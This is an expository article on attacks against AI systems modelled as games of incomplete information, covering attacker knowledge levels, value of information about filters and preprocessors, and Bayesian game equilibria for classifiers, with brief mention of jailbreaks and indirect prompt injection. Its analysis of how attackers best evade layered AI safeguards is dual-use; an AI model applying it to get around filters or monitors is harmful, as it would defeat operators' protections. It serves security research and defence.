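# Attacks on AI systems as games of incomplete information: what the attacker knows and how that limits success

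## Background: an attack as a game with hidden information

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. An attacker might want a spam message to reach an inbox, a forged photograph to pass an identity check, or a chatbot to produce text that its operator forbids. Success depends on skill, computing power, and knowledge of the target, because an attack that works on one system often fails on another. Operators seldom publish every detail of their systems, so attackers usually have to act on guesses. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, provides a way to work out how much this guessing limits their success.

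An attack targets the whole AI system, not just the model. For example, a system may clean up inputs before a classifier sees them, then pass the classifier's output to a filter that can overrule it. Each separable part is a component, and an attacker may know one component well without knowing anything about the others.

### Attacks and access

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained system handles it wrongly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) found that small additions to spam messages raised the share missed by a standard spam filter from 19% to 50%. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data the system learns from, so the fault is already in place when the system goes into use.

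Attacks on language models often consist of malicious instructions in ordinary text. A user may type them directly, as in a jailbreak, which aims to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. An attacker may also plant them in a web page or document that the model later reads, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls indirect prompt injection. Many such attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

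NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its training data, architecture and defences. An attacker who designs an attack against a known defence is called adaptive. A black-box attacker sees only the target's outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers learned in training), or the parameters but not the training data.

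Black-box attackers learn about a target by sending it inputs, called queries, and observing how it responds. Targets that return only an answer give the attacker less information than those that also return a confidence score. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to evade a classifier.

An attacker can also prepare an attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker builds or obtains to stand in for the target. Because the attacker knows the surrogate completely, this is in effect a white-box attack on a different model. The attacker then tries the result on the target, hoping that the difference between the models is small. An attack that also succeeds on the target is said to transfer. An attack prepared without any access to the target, not even queries, is called a no-box attack. NIST's scheme has no separate name for this case, though it describes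 surrogates that researchers trained without querying the target.

Rios Insua and colleagues argue that attackers almost never have white-box knowledge, except perhaps insiders, and that gray-box attacks are the most common type in security settings. Research has not followed that pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on models that handle images or sound as well as text. Of these, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 9 a mixture and only 4 gray-box. White-box tests are useful for finding out how a system holds up against the worst case, but they don't show what an attacker with partial knowledge could do. The term "gray-box" is also loose, since it covers both an attacker who lacks one setting and one who knows little beyond the architecture. Formal rankings of attacker knowledge allow finer comparisons.

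### Two filters

*Information Security Games* (Galinkin, 2021) defines a game as a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each outcome. A model of an attack must also state what each player knows. The players here are an attacker, who chooses among the available attacks, and a defender, who chooses how to set up the target. The simplest payoff to use is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

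Suppose that the target runs one of two filters, A or B, and that the attacker has time for one attempt with one of two attacks, a or b. The success rates, invented for illustration, are these:

| | Target runs filter A | Target runs filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 90% | 20% |
| Attack b | 20% | 90% |

An attacker who knows the filter picks the attack that fits it and succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who thinks A and B are equally likely has a 55% chance of success with either attack, the average of 90% and 20%. An attacker who is 80% sure of A should use attack a, which succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

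A player's prior is the set of probabilities the player assigns before seeing any evidence. If the attacker's prior probability of filter A is p, attack a succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.7p and attack b with probability 0.9 − 0.7p, so attack a is the better choice when p is above one half. Not knowing the filter lowers the attacker's chance of success by 0.7 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 35 percentage points at even odds and 14 points when the attacker is 80% sure of the filter. This loss equals the value of information, which is the rise in expected payoff from learning a fact before acting. A leaked document that names the filter would therefore raise the attacker's chance of success by the same amount.

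The size of the loss also depends on what attacks exist, because secrecy protects a target only to the extent that the best attack differs between set-ups. If the attacker had a third attack that succeeded 85% of the time against either filter, not knowing which filter was in use would lower their success rate by at most five percentage points, and keeping the filter secret would help the defender very little.

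*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalizes the attacker's reasoning. Its gray-box attacker lists the models that the target might be running and assigns each a prior probability. The attacker then averages the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities, and aims the attack at the average. The list can be infinite, and an attacker who sees some of the target's outputs can revise the weights. The two-filter example also uses the attacker's beliefs as weights, but it averages success rates instead of predictions.

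### Not knowing the game, and not seeing the move

Game theorists distinguish incomplete information from imperfect information. A player with incomplete information does not fully know what game is being played: what the other players want, what they can do, or what result a given combination of actions will produce. A player with imperfect information knows the rules but has not seen some earlier move. Galinkin illustrates the difference with familiar games. Chess has complete and perfect information. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because everyone knows the rules and the stakes but not the cards in other hands. The board game Ticket to Ride has perfect but incomplete information, because all moves are visible but each player's goal is secret.

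An attacker who knows that the defender chose between filters A and B, and knows how each behaves, but not which one the defender chose, is missing one move in the game. An attacker who doesn't know how the target will respond to a given input is missing part of the rules. Most real attackers are closer to the second situation, which was for a long time much harder to analyse because it involves an endless chain of beliefs. The attacker's choice depends on beliefs about the target, the defender's choice depends on beliefs about the attacker's beliefs, the attacker's choice depends on beliefs about those, and so on.

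The economist John Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding an imaginary lottery to the start of the game (*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, 1967). The lottery draws a type for each player, which consists of that player's private resources, aims and information. Players see only their own type, but they all know the odds of the lottery. Because the lottery and its odds are part of the rules, every player now knows the rules but not the full result of the draw. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, which existing methods could handle.

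Harsanyi's example is two competing firms, each unsure of the other's costs. One set of random draws determines each firm's costs and finances, and another determines how much each has found out about its rival. The same construction fits an attack on an AI system. One draw determines whether the target runs A or B, and a second determines whether the attacker has learned which. The 55% attacker and the 90% attacker are then two types of the same player in one game, so we can ask how the defender should act without knowing which type it faces.

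The device assumes that everyone knows the odds. Rios Insua and colleagues find assumptions of this kind doubtful in security, where adversaries try to conceal information from one another, and Harsanyi himself extended the theory to players whose beliefs are inconsistent with one another. In the two-filter example, the figure of 76% holds only if the filter really is A in four cases out of five, as the attacker believes. If defenders use each filter half the time, an attacker with the same belief succeeds 55% of the time. Against a defender who always runs B, the attacker succeeds only 20% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin to choose between the two attacks. Misplaced certainty can therefore hurt an attacker more than ignorance does.

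### Commitment, chance and equilibrium

So far the filter has been a given property of the target. If the defender instead chooses it, solely to keep the attacker's success rate down, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Real conflicts are seldom zero-sum, since an attack can leave both sides worse off, and Galinkin notes that some researchers assume they are because this lets them use powerful optimisation methods. The assumption is reasonable enough for a contest over a success rate alone.

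A defender who always runs A will eventually face attackers who have worked that out, and they will succeed 90% of the time. The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, a random choice with fixed probabilities. If the defender picks each filter with probability one half, neither attack succeeds more than 55% of the time. The attacker can also pick each attack with probability one half, which guarantees a 55% success rate whichever filter is running. The value of the game is therefore 55%, which is both the highest success rate the attacker can guarantee and the lowest limit the defender can enforce.

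In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. This describes many AI systems fairly well, because the operator puts a model into service and attackers can then study it. Their success depends on what they see. If the defender commits to a filter and the attacker observes it, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker knows only that the defender chooses by tossing a fair coin, and not the result, the rate stays at 55%. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) applies a similar scale to intruders in a computer network, who after a period of reconnaissance either see the defence exactly, hold a probabilistic belief about it, or have learned nothing reliable.

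The defender may also have incomplete information. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game to protect electricity systems. In this type of game, the defender has to commit to a strategy knowing only a probability distribution over the attacker's possible capabilities and intentions.

When players have types, a strategy must specify what each type would do. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of such strategies from which no type of any player gains by deviating, given its beliefs about the others. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that these are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the game with the lottery added. Suppose that half of all attackers are insiders who can see which filter is running, and that the defender cannot tell insiders from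 outsiders. In equilibrium the defender picks each filter half the time, insiders use the attack that works better against the filter they see, and outsiders pick each attack half the time. Insiders succeed 90% of the time and outsiders 55%, so the overall success rate is 72.5%. No one can do better by changing strategy alone. If the defender favoured A, for instance, outsiders would notice and switch to attack a.

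Some solved models have more realistic types, and one of them shows why a single attacker's success rate is a limited measure of a system's security. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who decide which systems to examine, some to report flaws and others to exploit them. Secrecy means that examining a system takes more effort, and malicious hackers are more willing to make that effort because they expect larger rewards. With enough hackers, a closed system is therefore more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems with no effort, and it concerns who finds a flaw first, not how well a given attacker does with given knowledge. Secrecy can hinder each attacker and still make the system less secure if it deters people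 who would have helped fix it.

In the two-filter example, the filter is the only thing the attacker does not know, so learning it restores the full 90% success rate. Most targets have more components. Suppose the target also cleans its inputs in one of two equally likely ways, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time if it fits both the cleaning step and the filter, and 20% of the time otherwise. An attacker who knows neither component succeeds 37.5% of the time, one who knows either of them 55%, and one who knows both 90%. Knowing one component therefore recovers 17.5 of the 52.5 percentage points lost through ignorance, or one third. If the cleaning step had barely affected the attack, knowing the filter alone would have recovered nearly all of the loss. An assessment of any real target therefore needs to measure both how much ignorance lowers the attacker's success and how much of that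 loss the attacker recovers by learning one component.

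## How an attacker's knowledge is defined, ranked and valued

The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box are too coarse for a target with several components. An attacker who knows only the filter and an attacker who knows only the cleaning step both count as gray-box, but one may succeed far more often than the other. Security researchers have therefore looked for more exact ways to describe what an attacker knows. Economists and statisticians have studied the related questions of when one body of information is better than another and what a single fact is worth to someone who must act on it.

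The labels also combine things that can vary separately. *SoK* (2026; short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of privacy attacks on systems that explain their decisions, distinguishes what the attacker knows about the model from what the system's interface discloses. Some systems return a gradient with each answer, which shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who receives gradients may not know any of the model's parameters, so "white-box" is wrong, but "black-box" is also misleading because a gradient can be far more useful than the answer alone. The survey instead describes each attack by six entries: the goal, knowledge of the model, the form of the output, access to explanations, other data the attacker holds, and the number of queries together with how freely the attacker can adapt them.

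*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It places attackers on four scales (position, knowledge, goal and persistence) and uses the usual three levels for knowledge.

Longer descriptions of attackers' knowledge make attacks harder to compare, because few attacks match on every entry. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a survey of attacks that copy a model, divides attackers' knowledge into 24 scenarios, some of which no study had examined. It concludes that comparing two attacks is in principle meaningful only if they assume the same knowledge, which would rule out most comparisons. Ranking knowledge allows more of them. If one attacker knows everything that another knows and still does worse against the same target, the attack itself is probably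 the reason.

### Knowledge as a set of oracles

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, built such a ranking for evasion attacks on image classifiers. They describe an attacker's knowledge as a set of oracles. An oracle is an imaginary machine that takes a question and returns a piece of information. Some oracles always return the same thing, such as the model's parameters. Others answer queries about particular inputs and may keep count of how many the attacker has left. The oracles fall into four categories:

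| Category | What an attacker may know |
|---|---|
| Model | The parameters, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, the confidence scores for queried inputs, or only the labels |
| Data | The training data, other data from the same distribution, or data from elsewhere |
| Training | The whole training procedure, or single facts about it, such as which measure of error it reduces |
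| Defence | The defence and its settings, the defence without its settings, or a list of possible defences |

Oracle X dominates oracle Y if an efficient procedure can always work out Y's answer from X's. Parameters dominate scores, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model and read off the scores. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Neither relation holds in reverse. Two models can give every input the same label and still differ in a score, and unless the model is linear, infinitely many sets of parameters may fit any finite number of scores. Knowing the exact architecture dominates having a list that contains it, and a short list dominates any longer list that includes all its entries.

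The result is a partial order, which means that some pairs have no ranking. For example, seeing the scores ranks neither above nor below knowing the exact architecture, since an attacker can't work out either from the other. An attacker with both outranks an attacker with only one. But an attacker who sees scores and has a list of architectures ranks neither above nor below one who sees only labels and knows the exact architecture. None of the three kinds of data outranks another, so an attacker moves up in that category only by adding another kind. The three levels of knowledge of the defence, however, can be ranked from lowest to highest.

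Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank knowledge within each category but not across categories, so they don't rank an attacker who has only the parameters against one who has the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures. This comparison matters a great deal for transfer because the second attacker has the knowledge needed to train a good surrogate model, and in the published results they compiled, the two kinds of attacker performed similarly against undefended models.

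Filling in the four categories can also reveal assumptions that the usual labels leave unstated. Fenaux and Kerschbaum did this for a paper on projected gradient descent, a standard evasion attack that improves an altered input in small steps. The paper tested five attackers and called three of them black-box, but all three had the target's training data and original training procedure, and two knew the defence in full. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude at different stages of a model's development, assumes by default that attackers know the defences, as is standard in computer security. But none of the 83 mostly recent attack papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered used any information about a defence.

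Domination depends only on whether one attacker could reproduce all of another's knowledge, not on how much the difference is worth. An attacker who has used queries to build a close copy of a model therefore ranks below one who has the model's parameters, even if the copy serves the attack equally well.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe an attack as a game to measure its success. The defender trains a model and sets up a check for suspicious inputs. The attacker has a set of oracles, a method for generating altered inputs, and a goal, which may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The attacker also has a version of the defender's check, possibly inexact, and generates inputs until one passes this version or the method starts to repeat itself. If none passes, the attacker loses. Otherwise the defender runs the real check on the input that passed, and the attacker loses if the check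 flags it. If it isn't flagged, the classifier labels the input, with any preprocessing the defender uses, and the attacker wins if the label meets the goal.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that the attack success rate overstates how well attacks work on poor classifiers, which mislabel many unaltered inputs. They propose a score that subtracts the square of the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs from the square of the attack's success rate. If a classifier gets 20% of unaltered inputs wrong, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. An attack that does worse than leaving the inputs alone has a negative score.

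This is a game in the cryptographer's sense, a procedure that ends in a win or a loss. It tests how well a given attack works with given knowledge. The defender has already chosen a model and a check, and neither side adjusts its strategy to the other's aims, so there is no equilibrium to find.

### Capability flags

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, use the same kind of game for a wider range of systems, including chatbots and agents. In cryptography, a system is secure if no attacker with stated powers and realistic computing resources gains more than a negligible advantage. Villa and colleagues record the attacker's powers with four flags:

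- `see_model`: the attacker sees the model that comes out of a round of training.
- `inject_learn`: the attacker can change the training data in a round.
- `inject_infer`: the attacker chooses the context, which is the material that reaches the model alongside the user's prompt, such as instructions from the developer or the output of a tool.
- `black_box`: the attacker can query the finished model.

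The attacker always chooses the prompt, and wins if the result breaks a rule that defines what counts as helpful and harmless. Trivial wins do not count, such as training the model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. To account for ordinary failures, Villa and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the probability of winning minus the probability that the system fails to give acceptable results when nobody attacks it. For example, a system that fails 5% of the time in normal use and 30% of the time under attack gives the attacker an advantage of 25 percentage points.

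Two of these flags describe knowledge and two describe the power to interfere, whereas Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles mostly describe knowledge. The flags are also much coarser, since none represents an attacker who knows the architecture or the defence but not the parameters. They do capture one kind of partial knowledge well. Because `see_model` applies to a particular round of training, it can represent an attacker who has seen a base model, such as a freely available one, but not the version an operator fine-tuned from it.

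Both frameworks describe what an attacker has, but neither assigns probabilities to the configurations the attacker still thinks possible. Without those probabilities, the value of one more fact cannot be calculated.

### When one signal is better than another

In the theory of information, a state is an unknown fact, and a signal is anything a player observes that bears on it. In the two-filter example, where the right attack succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 20%, the state is which filter is in place. Suppose that a leaked document identifies the filter correctly with probability 90%, and a rumour does so with probability 70%. A reader of the document could match the rumour's reliability by repeating the document's claim 75% of the time and stating the opposite otherwise: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The rumour is therefore a garbling of the document, which means it is equivalent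 to the document with random noise added.

The statistician David Blackwell proved that, in finite problems where one person acts alone, signal X is at least as useful as signal Y in every decision problem exactly when Y is a garbling of X. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) state the theorem in this form in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. At even odds, the attacker succeeds 83% of the time with the document, 69% with the rumour and 55% with neither.

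If neither signal is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision problem. This is true of a document that names the filter and one that names the cleaning step, because some attacks depend mainly on the filter and others on the cleaning step. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's order leaves some pairs unranked for a similar reason, and no ranking that held for every attack could rank them all. Domination is close to garbling but also requires that the attacker can do the conversion efficiently. Blackwell's order does not account for effort, so an attacker who has the data, code and random settings that produced a model counts as having its parameters too, even if repeating the training would cost far more than the attack could bring in.

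More information cannot lower a lone decision maker's expected payoff. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a short proof that plots the best achievable payoff against the decision maker's belief. In the two-filter example, the graph is V-shaped, at 55% in the middle and 90% at both ends. A signal raises the attacker's belief in some cases and lowers it in others, but the average belief stays at the starting point. Because the graph is convex, the average payoff after the signal is at least the payoff before it.

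The gain can be zero, because a signal has no value unless it might change the attacker's decision. An attacker who is 80% sure of filter A, and then hears the rumour that it is B, is still 63% sure of A and so uses the same attack. The leaked document is reliable enough to change this attacker's choice, and it raises the success rate from 76% to 83%.

If the defender knows that the attacker has the document, the defender's response might hurt the attacker more than the document helps, except in a zero-sum game. There, a strategy that guarantees 55% to an uninformed attacker still guarantees it to an informed one, who can ignore the new information. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's proof fixes the defender's strategy at the one that is best against the informed attacker. The attacker then faces a single-player decision problem, to which Blackwell's theorem applies.

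The economist Marcin Pęski extended Blackwell's order to zero-sum games in which both players receive signals. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) restates and generalizes his result. The attacker does at least as well in situation u as in situation v in every zero-sum game exactly when adding noise to the attacker's signal in u and to the defender's signal in v can make the two situations identical. An attacker is therefore never worse off when their own information improves or the defender's gets worse. This order is also partial, because if both sides learn something new, the attacker may gain in some games and lose in others.

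*Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, also gives an upper limit on how much information can matter. If chance picks the state and the most likely state has probability q, no change in what the players know can shift the value of a zero-sum game by more than 1 − q of the full range of payoffs. This limits how much protection a defender can get from secrecy. If 80% of targets run the same filter, learning which filter is in use cannot raise an attacker's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, however good the attacks are. With ten equally likely configurations, the limit is 90 points. In the two-filter example, learning the filter is always worth 70% of the limit.

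Facts about the opponent can also be valuable. The 2019 paper has an example of a signal that carries no information about the state, and so is useless to a lone decision maker, but is valuable in some zero-sum games because it is correlated with what the other player has observed. An attacker might benefit in this way from learning what a defender's monitoring has detected.

These results assume that players know how reliable their signals are. Trusting a planted document can hurt an attacker in the same way a mistaken prior can.

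### When knowing more does harm

A contest over a success rate is zero-sum, but the wider conflict may not be. When the players' interests partly coincide, giving one of them better information can leave that player, or everyone, worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black. If they guess the same colour, each receives $2. If they guess differently, whoever is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player picks the opposite colour, and each receives $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each receives only $2.

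Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study similar effects in games between an attacker and a defender, with an AI adviser that knows the state. They begin with games equivalent to zero-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same amount. In one, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one of them. If both choose the right place, they share the treasure. Without advice, each player can expect half of it. If only the defender is told the right place, the defender can expect three quarters, but if the advice is public, each player can again expect half. This is consistent with Pęski's order, since public advice informs both sides.

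Partial disclosure can be better for the defender than full disclosure or none. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states. In the first two, a defender who knows the state can always win, and in the other two an informed attacker can. Publishing the state every time gives the defender an expected payoff of one half, the same as publishing nothing. Publishing it only in the first two states raises the defender's payoff to three quarters.

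Their next game is not zero-sum, and private advice to the defender makes the defender worse off. There are two equally likely states. The defender may guess which one holds or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's:

| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
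| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without advice, a guess by the defender is right half the time. Guessing therefore gives the defender an average of −4 if the attacker chooses L and −3 if the attacker chooses R. Declining to guess gives the defender 1 if the attacker chooses L and 3 if the attacker chooses R, so the defender declines. The attacker can work this out and chooses R, which gives the attacker 1 instead of 0 and the defender 3.

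Suppose that the AI privately tells the defender the state. A correct guess gives the defender one more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the defender guesses. The attacker knows that the defender has an informed adviser and switches to L, which again gives the attacker 1 instead of 0. The defender receives 2, one less than before. The defender is worse off only because the attacker knows about the adviser. If the attacker did not know and kept choosing R, the defender would receive 4.

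In the last of these games, the attacker is the one who learns something. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publish proof of which. An attacker who cannot tell makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2 either way. If proof is available, the AI will publish it for a strong defender, because the attacker then stays away and the defender receives 3. But the attacker can now infer from silence that the defender is weak, and responds with a major attack that leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If the AI could bind itself in advance to publish nothing, it would prevent this. Otherwise, a promise of silence is not credible, because the AI always has a reason to publish proof when the defender is strong.

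What each side wants determines which of these results applies to an attack on an AI system. If both sides care only about whether the attack succeeds, more knowledge cannot lower the success rate the attacker can guarantee. But an operator who discovers a leak may take the whole system offline, even if it loses business by doing so. An attacker who was regularly using the system could then be worse off than without the leak.

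### What one component is worth

Chen and Waggoner define the value of a signal A as the expected payoff of someone who observes A and then makes the best decision available:

V(A) = E[ max over d of E[ u(d, e) | A ] ]

For an attacker, d is the choice of attack, e is the target's configuration and u(d, e) is the chance of success. The inner average is over the configurations still possible once the attacker has seen A, and the outer average is over the different things A might reveal. The value of knowing one component is how much V rises when the attacker learns its setting.

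In an invented example, a target has a filter and a preprocessor, each with two equally likely settings, chosen independently. The attacker guesses both settings and tunes the attack to them. The attack succeeds 90% of the time if both guesses are right, 50% if only the filter guess is right, 30% if only the preprocessor guess is right and 10% if both are wrong.

An attacker who knows neither component is equally likely to be in any of the four cases and succeeds 45% of the time, the average of the four rates. An attacker who knows only the filter is in one of the two cases where the filter guess is right, and succeeds 70% of the time. Knowing only the preprocessor gives 60%, and knowing both gives 90%. Compared with knowing neither, learning only the filter raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, learning only the preprocessor raises it by 15, and learning both raises it by 45.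 These figures also hold if a defender picks the settings to keep the success rate as low as possible, because the defender's best strategy is then to choose each setting with probability one half.

Learning both components adds 45 points, which is more than 25 and 15 combined. The two facts are complements, meaning that each is worth more to an attacker who already has the other. The filter is worth 25 points to an attacker who knows nothing and 30 to one who knows the preprocessor, while the preprocessor is worth 15 points and 20 points respectively. Facts are substitutes if each is worth less once the attacker has the other. With two equally likely and independent settings for each component, the difference between the value of both facts together and the sum of their separate values is

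(both right − only filter right − only preprocessor right + both wrong) ÷ 4

provided that tuning the attack to a known setting is never a mistake. Here this is (90 − 50 − 30 + 10) ÷ 4 = 5 points, so the facts are only mild complements. Other targets can behave very differently, as the following success rates show:

| How the attack depends on the guesses | Knows neither | Knows filter | Knows preprocessor | Knows both |
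|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 30% or 10%, as above | 45% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 90% if the filter guess is right, otherwise 20% | 55% | 90% | 55% | 90% |
| 90% if at least one guess is right, otherwise 10% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% if both guesses are right or both are wrong, otherwise 20% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 90% |

In the second row, the filter is a bottleneck. An attacker who knows it recovers the entire loss, while knowing only the preprocessor recovers none of it. An operator who kept the preprocessor secret but let the filter leak would have no protection left. In the third row, the two facts are substitutes, so knowing either one recovers the entire loss.

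The last row is the opposite extreme, where each fact is useless without the other. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the same pattern in forecasting. Two experts each see one random bit, and the task is to predict whether the bits differ. Neither bit improves the prediction on its own, but together they determine the answer. A defender would like every target to be of this kind, because a single leak would then not help the attacker.

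The value of learning one component also depends on its correlation with the others. Suppose that the success rates are those in the first row, but that operators always ship each filter with its own preprocessor. An attacker who knows neither setting now succeeds 50% of the time by guessing one of the two packages. Learning either component reveals the other, so one leak raises the success rate to 90%. Components that operators buy as a bundle or leave on default settings may be easy to infer from one another, and counting them as separate secrets would then overstate the protection.

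The value of knowing a component also depends on how many settings it could have. If the filter in the first row had ten equally likely settings instead of two, an attacker who knew neither component would succeed 25% of the time. An attacker who knew only the filter would still succeed 70% of the time, but one who knew only the preprocessor would succeed 36% of the time. The filter would then account for 45 of the 65 percentage points lost through ignorance, compared with 25 of 45 before.

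Whether two facts are substitutes or complements depends on the attack as well as on the facts. Chen and Waggoner found that, apart from trivial cases, essentially no signals are substitutes in every decision problem. Fenaux and Kerschbaum reached a similar view of real attackers' knowledge by comparing published attacks. Training data and details of the training procedure add little for an attacker who has the model's parameters, but are crucial for one who must rely on transfer.

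Whether facts are substitutes or complements affects how easily someone with limited time can decide what to find out. Chen and Waggoner show that if the facts are substitutes, efficient methods can choose a set within a budget that is worth at least 63% of the best possible set. If they are complements, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result, because facts that look worthless individually may be decisive together.

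It also affects how to read experiments. A researcher can reveal one component to an attacker who otherwise knows nothing, or hide one component from an attacker who otherwise knows everything. In the first row of the table, the preprocessor is worth 15 points when the researcher reveals it and 20 when the researcher hides it. In the last row, the figures are 0 and 35. One kind of experiment can therefore show that a component is irrelevant when the other kind, on the same target, would show that it is essential.

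## Theory: Bayesian games in which each side is unsure of the other

The calculations so far assumed that the attacker has some beliefs about the target and that the defender's aims are known. Operators are often just as unsure about attackers. A bank does not know how much a fraudster would gain from a transaction, and an email provider does not know which spammers will reword their messages. A Bayesian game can represent both kinds of uncertainty, and researchers have solved several such games for classifiers.

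### Types, strategies and equilibrium

In Rios Insua and colleagues' version, the defender chooses a classifier d and the attacker simultaneously chooses an attack a. Each player has a type, τ_D or τ_A, which determines that player's payoffs and beliefs. For a spam filter, the defender's type might be the harm from losing a genuine message, and the attacker's type might be the profit from a delivered spam message. The prior π(τ_D, τ_A) gives the probability of each pair of types, and both players know it, as in Harsanyi's lottery.

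The defender's strategy is a function d(τ_D) that names a classifier for each type, and the attacker's is a function a(τ_A) that names an attack. Let u_D and u_A be the average payoffs from a given classifier and attack to a player of a given type. The strategies d* and a* form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every type and every alternative classifier d or attack a,

E[ u_D(d*(τ_D), a*(τ_A), τ_D) | τ_D ] ≥ E[ u_D(d, a*(τ_A), τ_D) | τ_D ]

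E[ u_A(d*(τ_D), a*(τ_A), τ_A) | τ_A ] ≥ E[ u_A(d*(τ_D), a, τ_A) | τ_A ]

The defender averages over the attacker's possible types, and the attacker over the defender's.

In much of the work on classifiers, only the attacker has a type. The defender picks one classifier to use against a mixture of attackers, and each type of attacker picks the best reply to it. Such models show how to train a classifier when attackers' aims are unknown, but they are of little use for studying an attacker's ignorance, because every attacker in them can work out the defender's strategy. If the defender has the secret type instead, the attacker has to find one attack for a mixture of targets, and the best compromise may work poorly against all of them.

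### Attackers with unknown costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, studied a defender who fits a regression model, which predicts a number such as a spam score. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the theory to a wider range of costs. The defender chooses a list of weights w, and the prediction for an input x is x·w, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The attacker changes each input x_i to x̄_i and wants the prediction to be z_i. In the simplest version the attacker's cost is

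Σ c_i (x̄_i·w − z_i)² + Σ ‖x̄_i − x_i‖²

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from what the attacker wants, and the second measures how much the attacker changed the inputs. Only the attacker knows c_i, the importance of input i to the attacker. The defender has a prior over these numbers and minimises the expected prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The two sides' aims conflict, but the game is not zero-sum, since a spammer's profit is not the exact reverse of an email provider's errors.

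For given weights, the attacker's best reply changes the prediction from x·w to

x̄·w = (x·w + c‖w‖² z) ÷ (1 + c‖w‖²)

The attack therefore moves the prediction a fraction c‖w‖² ÷ (1 + c‖w‖²) of the way to the attacker's goal. If ‖w‖ = 1 and c is equally likely to be 0 or 9, half of attackers do nothing and the other half move the prediction 90% of the way, so the average shift is 45%. A defender who replaced the unknown c with its mean of 4.5 would prepare for a shift of 82%. The difference between planning for the average attacker and planning for the actual mixture of attackers grows with the spread of the prior.

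Guo and colleagues express the equilibrium as a variational inequality. Let β stand for both strategies together, meaning the defender's weights and the attacker's whole function from costs to altered data. Let T(β) be the gradients of the two players' costs, each with respect to that player's own choice. If each cost is smooth, and convex in the player's own choice, then β* is an equilibrium exactly when

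⟨T(β*), β − β*⟩ ≥ 0 for every permitted β

where the angle brackets denote an inner product averaged over the prior. In words, no small permitted change would lower either player's own cost.

An equilibrium exists if T is continuous and monotone and the sets of permitted strategies are convex and compact (a stronger form of closed and bounded). It is also unique if T is strictly monotone, meaning that ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ > 0 for any two different β and β′. If two different strategies β and β′ were both equilibria, then ⟨T(β), β′ − β⟩ and ⟨T(β′), β − β′⟩ would both be at least zero, and adding them would give ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. If the sets are closed and convex but not compact, it is enough for the same product to be at least some fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between β and β′, which is a stronger condition. The uniqueness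 conditions of Großhans and colleagues covered only quadratic costs like those above, while the newer ones also apply to other convex costs, such as the logistic function common in spam filtering.

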